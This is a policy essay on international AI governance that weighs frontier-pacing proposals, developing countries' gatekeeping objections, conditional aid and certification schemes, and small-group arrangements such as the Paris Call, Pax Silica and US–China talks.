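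The statement's central request is addressed to one government and gives developing countries no role. In its assessment of the statement, the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification. This would involve more governments, but only those that already have some expertise. The Center for American Progress wanted the United States and China to use their September 2026 dialogue to discuss loss of control and begin talking about how to moderate the pace of AI development, without expecting a treaty.

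Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement and then published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The steps need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes that difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe. A second part, published in November, covers legislation, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

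Amodei's steps sort countries by political system, so they include no specific role for developing countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that this amounts to governance by a closed group of states and leaves universal participation a distant aspiration, even though a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people everywhere.

### The gatekeeping objection

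The main objection to putting safety first is that rules can preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above its computing limit but let people keep using existing AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times the computing power the limit would allow. Under the draft, a newcomer in Lagos or Dhaka could not legally train a model the same way.

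Some of those calling for restraint also say openly that they want to stay ahead. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A few months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. This gives other countries a reason to distrust the proposed restraint, although it doesn't make the risks less real.

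Governments raised the problem at the UN in September 2026. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria was blunter in the General Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mentioned their mineral resources, which give them some bargaining power over AI hardware.

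These governments disagree about safety rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's opposed regulating in advance, arguing that it would give some people power over what others can create. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Nigeria and Argentina came closest to rejecting the safety-first approach. Most of the others wanted access to the technology or a say in the rules, and a safety agreement could offer both.

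Defenders of safety rules can reply that the leaders would lose most from a limit on frontier training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under their proposed agreement. A country with no frontier developer would lose only the option to train frontier models later. Whether latecomers gain depends on where the limit is. A limit above today's best models would give them time to catch up, but the draft by Scher and colleagues sets it below those models, so newcomers could not develop models the way the leaders did.

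Another reply is that most countries don't need frontier models to benefit from AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel advised in November that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones for particular tasks, while guardrails apply to frontier models. This is a good answer to the charge that slowing the frontier would stop development, but a weaker defence of other safety measures. Countries can adapt open-weight models only if companies keep releasing them, so a ban on releasing dangerous ones could leave countries with fewer models to adapt. Scher and colleagues would also require anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. That could put a modest national computing centre under international inspection.

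Developing countries also have their own reason to want frontier AI to be safe, since they have fewer means to cope with an attack or an accident. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a system that leaves out much of the world will lack legitimacy and struggle with verification. The verification point is weaker while most of the chips are in two countries, though it will get stronger as chips spread. A limit agreed by the United States and China could take effect without Pakistan's consent, but many other governments would have to accept it for it to last more than a couple of years, and several have already said what they want in return.

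## The case for trading help and access for safety commitments

Developing countries want technology, and the people who worry most about catastrophe want every country to accept safety rules. Supporters of conditionality would trade one for the other. Nuclear, ozone and trade treaties all contain similar exchanges.

One moral argument for sharing AI's benefits is that everyone bears some of the risk, so everyone should share the gains. But many international agreements look more like deals, as Sastry and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their example is the Nagoya Protocol, which one can crudely read as payment for access to genetic resources.

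A deal requires each side to have something the other wants. Most developing countries have no frontier AI development that they could offer to stop, but they can offer to license the data centres on their territory, stop the resale of advanced chips, turn away developers escaping stricter rules elsewhere, and close their markets to unsafe products.

### How a condition changes a choice

Suppose that a safeguard such as inspecting data centres costs a state 10 and brings it 6. The state would lose 4 by adopting it, so it declines, even if the safeguard would be worth 20 to the rest of the world. Other countries could gain by paying the state to adopt the safeguard, but they have to make the payment conditional on its doing so.

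| Help on offer | Result if the state skips the safeguard | Result if it adopts the safeguard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 | Skips |
| Worth 5, no condition | 5 | 1 | Skips |
| Worth 5, only with the safeguard | 0 | 1 | Adopts |

Help worth more than 4 changes the state's choice if it is conditional on adopting the safeguard. Unconditional help of any size doesn't, because the state gets it either way and still saves 4 by skipping the safeguard.

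Most current capacity-building resembles the middle row. Neither the General Assembly's Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building nor the Global Digital Compact makes help conditional on following a safety rule. These texts may do a lot for development, but they give a government no new reason to accept a safeguard it doesn't want.

Unconditional help can still change the state's choice if it lowers the cost of the safeguard itself. If a donor trains the inspectors and the cost falls from 10 to 5, a state that gets a benefit of 6 from the safeguard gains 1 by adopting it and needs no further persuasion. This is a good argument for building oversight capacity in particular. Such help does little for safeguards that mostly protect other countries, since a state that gets almost nothing from a safeguard will decline it even at a low cost.

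A condition also needs checking, because a state could take the help and secretly skip the safeguard. Suppose it loses all the help if caught. With help worth 5, complying leaves the state with 1, while cheating leaves it with an average of 5 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of detection. Complying is the better choice only if p is at least 80%. If the help is worth 8, a 50% chance of detection is enough. Donors can therefore make up for weak inspection with bigger rewards, up to a point.

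### Market access in return for certification

The most detailed design relies on trade. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. To qualify, a state would have to write minimum safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

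Under one version of the standards, each state would license AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would check the regulators. Many smaller countries could not afford a regulator like this, so the organisation would offer to do the technical monitoring for them and leave legal penalties to their governments. It would also lend experts to countries that wanted to build their own regulator. As in the example, the design would both reward the safeguard and lower its cost.

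A state that broke the rules would lose its certificate and the trade that depends on it. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short of international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest going further and certifying only states that enforce the trade ban. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others, but under this proposal a government that kept trading with one would risk its own certificate.

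Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others suggesting that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess, so the figures are better evidence that governments changed their laws than that money laundering fell.

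The design still requires agreement on safety, because certification would start only once there was enough consensus on minimum standards. Governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately, which might stop a dispute over one from blocking the other. The standards would be hard to settle. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, a tenth of the level the EU uses to identify models with systemic risk.

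Customs officers would also have trouble applying the import rule. Aircraft are registered, but a machine part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to change. They think the restrictions could comply with international trade law, which allows measures to protect safety and national security as long as they aren't disguised protectionism.

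### Money, models and computing power

Other proposals offer rewards more like conventional aid. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things that leading AI states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the income AI generates. One of the several motives they give for sharing is to get countries to adopt safety standards. For that purpose, they describe a "Grand Bargain" in which an alliance of countries would commit to safe development, share the benefits and keep high-risk models from non-members. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology.

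Dennis and colleagues present a set of options more than a finished design, so the checks depend on what is offered. Auditors could examine how a recipient uses shared resources. Cloud companies could classify their customers' work to make sure nobody uses donated computing power to train a dangerous model.

The penalty for breach also depends on the reward. A developer can cut off a country's online access to a model, and a cloud company can switch off computing power. A donor can withhold future funding, though it probably won't recover money it has already given. Nobody can take back an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so open models, which the UN Secretary-General favours for developing countries, are close to useless as a reward for continued compliance.

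They also weaken the bargain because a government has little reason to accept inspections in return for something it can download free. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. Other forms of access still have value. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. Computing power will probably keep its bargaining value longer than access to any particular model, because chips remain scarce.

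The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had many Chinese contributors, combines safety and help but attaches its most explicit condition to development. Its co-leads were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also worked with Trager on the certification proposal. The paper draws lessons from the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement, the World Health Organization's rapid outbreak reporting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of inspection and technical assistance.

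For development, the report recommends controlled sharing of technology, AI funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, and bonds to finance AI development. For safety, countries would regularly test frontier models together and publish the results. If they found a potentially catastrophic risk, they could jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a deployment. The report also argues that major countries can abandon international commitments too easily.

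Under the explicit condition, lenders would forgive part of a country's debt if it met targets for building technological capacity. This rewards a government for development it presumably wants anyway. Lenders could also forgive debt in return for safety measures, such as opening a competent testing institute or starting to report serious incidents. These measures would be easy to check, and rewarding them would probably cause less resentment than a trade ban.

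### One treaty or several

A bargain can also fail if states can sign only part of it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty that would set common aims and leave the details to separate protocols. One protocol might cover access to AI, another the sharing of income and another public safety. States would negotiate and sign each protocol individually, so a government could join the one on access without joining the one on safety.

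Separate protocols for safety and access would let governments act quickly on safety, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues think is the most urgent subject, without waiting for a deal on redistribution. They believe that a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe may make agreement easier on safety than on other AI problems. But when negotiating the UN texts, governments found it much easier to promise help than to agree on safety rules. If negotiators wanted to trade access for safety commitments, they could open the access protocol only to states that had joined the safety protocol.

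The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four groups by risk. States could regulate the least dangerous as they liked and would license the next group under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third group, and nobody could develop the most dangerous until adequate controls existed. An agency would monitor whether states complied and would license and audit companies directly in countries without a qualified body of their own. If a state broke the rules, the agency would recommend a response, an adjudicator could propose penalties, and a political council would decide on sanctions.

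A council could take circumstances into account, but its most powerful members might also protect themselves or their allies. Trager and colleagues similarly object to referring violations to the UN Security Council, which they consider too politicised and too slow for AI. They prefer to build the penalty into each country's trade law. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge they have not worked out how to persuade states to join institutions that limit their AI development, or how to verify and enforce those limits.

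A joint laboratory could link access more closely to safety commitments. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that states create a consortium by treaty and share the benefits of its research among members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a less restrictive version, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. In both cases, members could make safety duties a condition of joining. But the benefits of the research would be easier to share than the research work itself. Hausenloy and colleagues would require security checks for researchers, and they accept that fear of misuse may mean choosing them more selectively than a globally inclusive project would like.

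### Why leaders are harder to move

In the illustration, a fund that paid 5 to each of 30 other states would cost 150. If a leading AI state expected to gain 200 from developing AI without restraint, even receiving the entire fund would not offset the loss of that gain. Leading states are also the most likely donors, so they would largely be paying themselves.

The leader might decide differently if its rival also held back. Perhaps 150 of the 200 comes from getting ahead of a rival, or from not falling behind one. If the rival stops too, the leader gives up only 50 by stopping, and protection from a shared catastrophe might be worth more than that. This is why proposals to limit frontier development start with the United States and China, and why each would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

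Penalties are the other possibility. A leading state whose companies earn a lot abroad would suffer if other countries refused their products. But it may also be its trading partners' biggest customer, or their only source of the best models, so they may hesitate to penalise it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left their regime, others might follow until little remained. They would give the most advanced AI states more say in the organisation to keep them in, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology.

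The leaders would also face the least intrusive checks. Trager and colleagues leave inspection of frontier companies to national regulators because international inspectors might leak technical secrets to rivals. The organisation would judge whether the American or Chinese regulator was doing its job, without necessarily seeing the same evidence as the regulator. These governments may not accept more than that, but other countries would have to rely heavily on the honesty of the two states whose conduct matters most.

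Conditional help therefore works better for spreading a rule than for creating one at the frontier. If the United States and China agreed on limits, other states could undermine them by hosting developers or accumulating chips, and a share of the benefits could persuade those states to cooperate. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a credible promise of benefits might also dissuade a country from starting a risky AI programme of its own. They add that sharing technology could have the opposite effect if it narrows the gap with the leaders, because the country may then believe it can win a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

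### Coercion, broken promises and misuse

Many recipients would see conditions as coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Suppose a country already has access worth 5. If the leading states cut off that access and restore it only with the safeguard, the country ends up with 1. It will probably sign, since the alternative is 0, but it will be worse off than before the restriction.

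The certification plan is open to this criticism because it threatens market access that countries already have. Trager and colleagues reply that every country would gain protection from unsafe AI, and that the monitoring service would keep the cost of joining low. They also want an organisation to share safe AI technology. Their reply is stronger if countries without frontier companies help to write the standards, which Trager and colleagues recommend, and if the leading AI countries have to meet the same standards.

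Competition between suppliers gives recipients some protection against coercion. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. But rivalry also means that a supplier has to offer much more help to secure an honest safety condition. Suppose a safeguard would reduce a country's benefit by 4, and the country can accept only one offer. If one supplier offers help worth 5 without conditions, the other has to offer more than 9 to secure the safeguard. The obvious remedy is for both suppliers to attach the same condition, but the two governments would first have to agree on safety.

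Poor countries also have good reason to doubt that the help will arrive. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. Companies can also back out of their promises. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement. In the example, a state that sees a 50% chance of receiving the promised help would want an offer worth more than 8 before accepting the safeguard.

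Cass-Beggs and colleagues think states and companies are more likely to accept and honour redistribution if they commit to it before AI produces the gains. Legally binding commitments would help, and so would paying in instalments as the recipient carries out the safeguard. Trade access has the advantage of not depending on a parliament voting for foreign aid every year.

The third worry is that the help could make AI more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues accept that wider access could help people build weapons or help governments spy on their citizens, and that more competitors at the frontier might mean less careful testing. In some cases, they write, the harm could outweigh the benefits. They suggest starting with electricity and internet infrastructure, or narrow tools for health and farming, which are harder to misuse. For more capable systems, they favour "structured access", in which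 people use a model through a connection that lets the developer limit what they do with it.

Structured access makes it easier for suppliers to stop misuse and enforce conditions, but the same control makes it easier for them to coerce recipients. A health ministry that runs its hospitals on a foreign model can't easily refuse the supplier's new demands. Recipients could ask for a fixed list of conditions, notice before any suspension, and a decision by someone other than the supplier. Each of these protections would also slow the response to a real breach.

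Some civil society groups want AI governance to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate diplomacy, under which all states share a duty but those with more means and more responsibility for the problem do more. For AI, this could mean that leading states accept the strictest limits and pay for other countries' oversight, while poorer states start with lighter duties. Leading states would then owe this help, which might make the conditions attached to it easier to accept. But duties would have to depend on risk as well as national income. A poor country that hosts a very large data centre would have the same duty to secure it as a rich country, although it could have a stronger claim on others to pay.

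## The case for leaving safety to small groups and national governments

If help comes with a safety condition, someone has to write that condition, and two quite different camps would not leave this to global forums. Some scholars of international institutions think that many overlapping bodies can govern a complicated subject better than one. They would have universal forums handle development and small groups of capable states settle safety. The United States government under President Donald Trump rejects centralised global governance of AI and prefers national rules, exports and alliances. The two camps agree on who should make safety rules but not on how strict the rules should be.

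### Many bodies with none on top

Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, defined a regime complex as several partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with no hierarchy among them. They studied the rules on who owns the genes of crops and wild plants, over which the UN's food agency, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization all had a say. Governments took each question to whichever forum suited them, and sorted out many of the contradictions when they put the rules into practice at home.

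Keohane and Victor (2011) applied the idea to global warming in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They thought governments' interests differed too much, and governments were too unsure of one another, for a single comprehensive treaty to work well. A looser set of bodies, they argued, could adapt as knowledge changed and treat different parts of the problem differently. They didn't think every regime complex was good, and proposed judging each by criteria that include coherence, accountability and fairness.

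The argument also applies fairly well to AI, because different AI risks require cooperation among different groups of countries. A forum with 193 members is much better suited to defending hospitals against hackers than to limiting frontier training.

Dividing the work this way makes it harder to trade access for safeguards. If diplomats discuss access at the UN while a few governments settle safeguards elsewhere, neither forum can make one conditional on the other. A developing country could accept training places in one forum and ignore the rules of the other. A small group can get around this only by offering its own rewards.

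### Why Washington prefers national rules

The American position is recent. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States led the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

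The United States does accept some voluntary texts. It refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit but endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar argues that only the Paris statement could have led to limits on American regulatory freedom. Nawar is an economist at Cairo University, so this is an outsider's reading of American motives, but it fits what American officials have said.

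The administration offers other countries technology instead of global rules, which amounts to capacity-building on commercial terms for those it regards as partners. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order that created a programme to promote American "full-stack" AI abroad, which roughly means selling chips, models and applications together. Chiang's list of the Action Plan's headings includes exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

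There is a good argument for leaving safety to national governments. They can pass laws with penalties, send in inspectors and take companies to court, and the UN has none of these powers over AI developers. Voters can also remove a government that handles safety badly. A global body would have to include rival powers, which might obstruct it or use its inspections to learn one another's secrets.

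But the argument assumes that governments use their powers. A June 2026 executive order set up a scheme for American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the scheme is voluntary, and that the order disclaims any compulsory licensing and states no purpose for the access except to identify which models the scheme covers. A federal standards centre also has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate models before release. So in the United States, leaving safety to the national government still means relying largely on companies' consent.

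### Who has joined what

Small groups have produced at least five arrangements that bear on AI safety or security. None is legally binding, and China takes part only in its talks with the United States.

| Arrangement | Participants | US government | Chinese government | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members | Founding member | Not a founding member | Methods for testing advanced AI |
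| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies by 10 November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Evaluation, company duties, incident reporting |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Leads it | Outside | Supply chains for chips, minerals and AI |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Signed | Outside | Controls and audits inside companies |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Takes part | Takes part | AI incidents and military decisions |

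The network of testing institutes is the most technical of these. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods for testing models, which would help any government that later wanted a common threshold. Membership doesn't oblige a country to block a model that fails a test.

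Southeast Asian governments established the ASEAN AI Safety Network in 2025, when Malaysia chaired the regional bloc. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a discussion in New Delhi at which Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, presented the network. He wanted work on AI risk to outlast the governments that began it, and warned that standards without the capability to enforce them would be strong only on paper. A small group like this can also build oversight capacity, because neighbours facing the same online fraud and deepfakes can share their few experts.

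### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security goes further on safety than anything the General Assembly has adopted. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories also include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

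On the ladder of safety agreement, the Call clearly reaches the second rung, a common list of risks. It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, which the American-led UN resolution of 2024 left out. It also contains duties for developers and governments. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential channel. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

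Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for sharing news of incidents would help. The text sets no common threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. The Dutch version calls for urgent results on verification, a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version, but leaves the checking to national authorities and outside evaluators.

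The Call's firmest commitment also depends on national governments. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This could mean a great deal for a developer in a country with demanding standards, but it adds much less for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose federal government has disclaimed compulsory licensing. Small groups and national governments are supposed to be alternatives to a global rule, but here the small group leaves the hardest question, which standards to require, to each national government.

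### Pax Silica and the White House accord

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is about a different kind of security. Its members want reliable supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI infrastructure, and less exposure to economic pressure. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama. By then, the United States and 34 other countries had also signed a separate statement in favour of AI growth.

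On 15 November, ten of the partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups, including one on AI adoption and one on technology security, but did not specify how they would carry out their commitments.

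Pax Silica can offer some of the rewards that a bargain over safety would need. In Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and a $50 million package to help Panama adopt an AI logistics platform. The group also has leverage over hardware, since the Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, joined in June, and Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. It could in principle make access to chips depend on a safety rule, but its members have not agreed on one. The help may also be slow to arrive. In mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that the State Department had chosen anyone to carry out the Panama project.

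The White House accord does concern dangerous models. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
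3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord could change conduct, since a company without an outside auditor would have to get one. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, as Mascellino reports. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation that Washington has made its official response to a series of safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but said it was only "a start".

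The accord and the Paris Call each include some companies that the other lacks, which is how a regime complex is supposed to work. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. No Chinese company signed either, so both leave out the developers in one of the two leading AI states.

### Washington and Beijing

Only talks between the two governments could close that gap. They held an AI dialogue in September 2026, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts with Trump's public rejection of such limits. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Such a channel could stop one government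 from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the government that knows about the incident decides to use it.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The UN's main AI texts of 2024 exclude military uses of AI, so this agreement is a point in favour of small groups. It also seems broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

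However, "involved" is vague enough to cover both an officer who studies each target and one who switches on a system that then picks hundreds of targets by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By late November, the two governments had published no common rule on military or civilian AI.

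### When small groups are faster

The usual argument for small groups is that they agree faster, and simple arithmetic supports it. If each government has an independent 95% chance of accepting a proposed rule, ten governments would all accept it about 60% of the time, while all 193 UN members would do so about once in 20,000 attempts. Universal forums avoid failing this often by weakening the text until nobody objects, which is roughly what happened to the safety language in the General Assembly's resolutions.

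Two governments that each have a 30% chance of accepting a rule will both accept it only 9% of the time, a much lower chance than for the ten willing governments. A small group therefore helps little when the few governments that matter most are also the most reluctant. France could quickly gather willing partners for the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign, even though Bessent took part in the meeting. Reluctance also takes different forms. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But China was also absent from the Paris Call, so a government that favours safeguards in general may not accept a text that others wrote.

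A willing group can still influence those outside it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued at the New Delhi discussion that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. He said developers would have to listen if the countries in this larger group used their markets together. The Paris Call includes no such threat. Its supporters may be hoping to widen it first. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

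Separate groups can also develop incompatible tests. At a UN-linked summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models and invited organisations worldwide to join. If its tests differ from the institute network's, a model could pass one set and fail the other, and its developer would naturally publicise the pass. This is Keohane and Victor's first concern, whether the parts fit together. Comparing methods is an easy remedy, since laboratories can do it without their governments agreeing on a limit.

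### What excluded states are owed

Governments outside a small group can object that it makes rules for them without consulting them. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily called the partners in Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The complaint carries less weight because China's own World AI Cooperation Organization is not much larger. Its founding agreement was signed by 29 countries, while Pax Silica had 24 signatories in June. Less powerful countries have a stronger objection. Nawar warns that countries that don't help draft standards will have to import them later, whether or not those standards reflect local priorities.

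One reply is that excluded states benefit anyway. If the United States and China prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI, Bolivia and Chad are safer too, even if they contribute nothing. A government that cared only about avoiding such a catastrophe should prefer an effective rule agreed by two states to an ineffective one agreed by 193.

This argument is persuasive for the gravest risks, but it covers fewer risks than it seems to. A small group will work on the dangers its own members fear. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank told the New Delhi discussion that developing countries often receive systems built for different conditions and risk tolerances. A model safe enough for a Canadian hospital may not be safe enough for a Malawian one with fewer doctors to catch its mistakes. Some rules would harm outsiders too. An export control that keeps chips from careless developers may also keep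 them from a university in Dakar.

The reply also depends on risk falling, and outsiders need a way to judge whether it has. Small groups can help by admitting countries that have no frontier developer, as the institute network did with Kenya and the Paris Call with Sierra Leone. They can also publish what they find. The Paris Call promises a public repository of evaluation results. A government that had no part in the talks could use those results to decide whether to allow a model into its hospitals and ministries.

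## What states disagree about when they disagree about AI safety

Two governments can read the same evaluation results and make opposite decisions about a model. They may worry about different harms, or disagree about how likely the same harm is. They may agree on the likelihood but not on how much risk is acceptable, or agree on all of this and still dispute who has the right to decide. Capacity-building can help settle factual disagreements, such as how likely a harm is, but how much risk to accept and who should decide are not questions of fact.

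### Four disagreements

States disagree most visibly about which risks count. Some governments start with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on power grids and loss of control over AI systems. Others start with bias, lost jobs, dependence on foreign suppliers and exclusion from the technology. These more ordinary failures can also kill people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a case in which machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A health ministry there could reasonably give such errors priority over the risk of losing control of AI.

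Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are also concerned about capacity-building. They object that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself, and so avoids asking who profits from its spread or whether AI works in development projects at all.

If more governments could test AI models, their lists of AI risks would probably become more alike. A ministry that tests a model in local languages will find failures that developers in California missed, and its staff may also learn what the model can do in a biology laboratory. But governments with similar lists can still rank the risks differently, and a ministry with six inspectors has to choose which risks to address first.

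Governments also disagree about how likely each harm is, and the evidence often doesn't settle the question. The UN panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the danger. More familiar risks, such as job losses, are also uncertain. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

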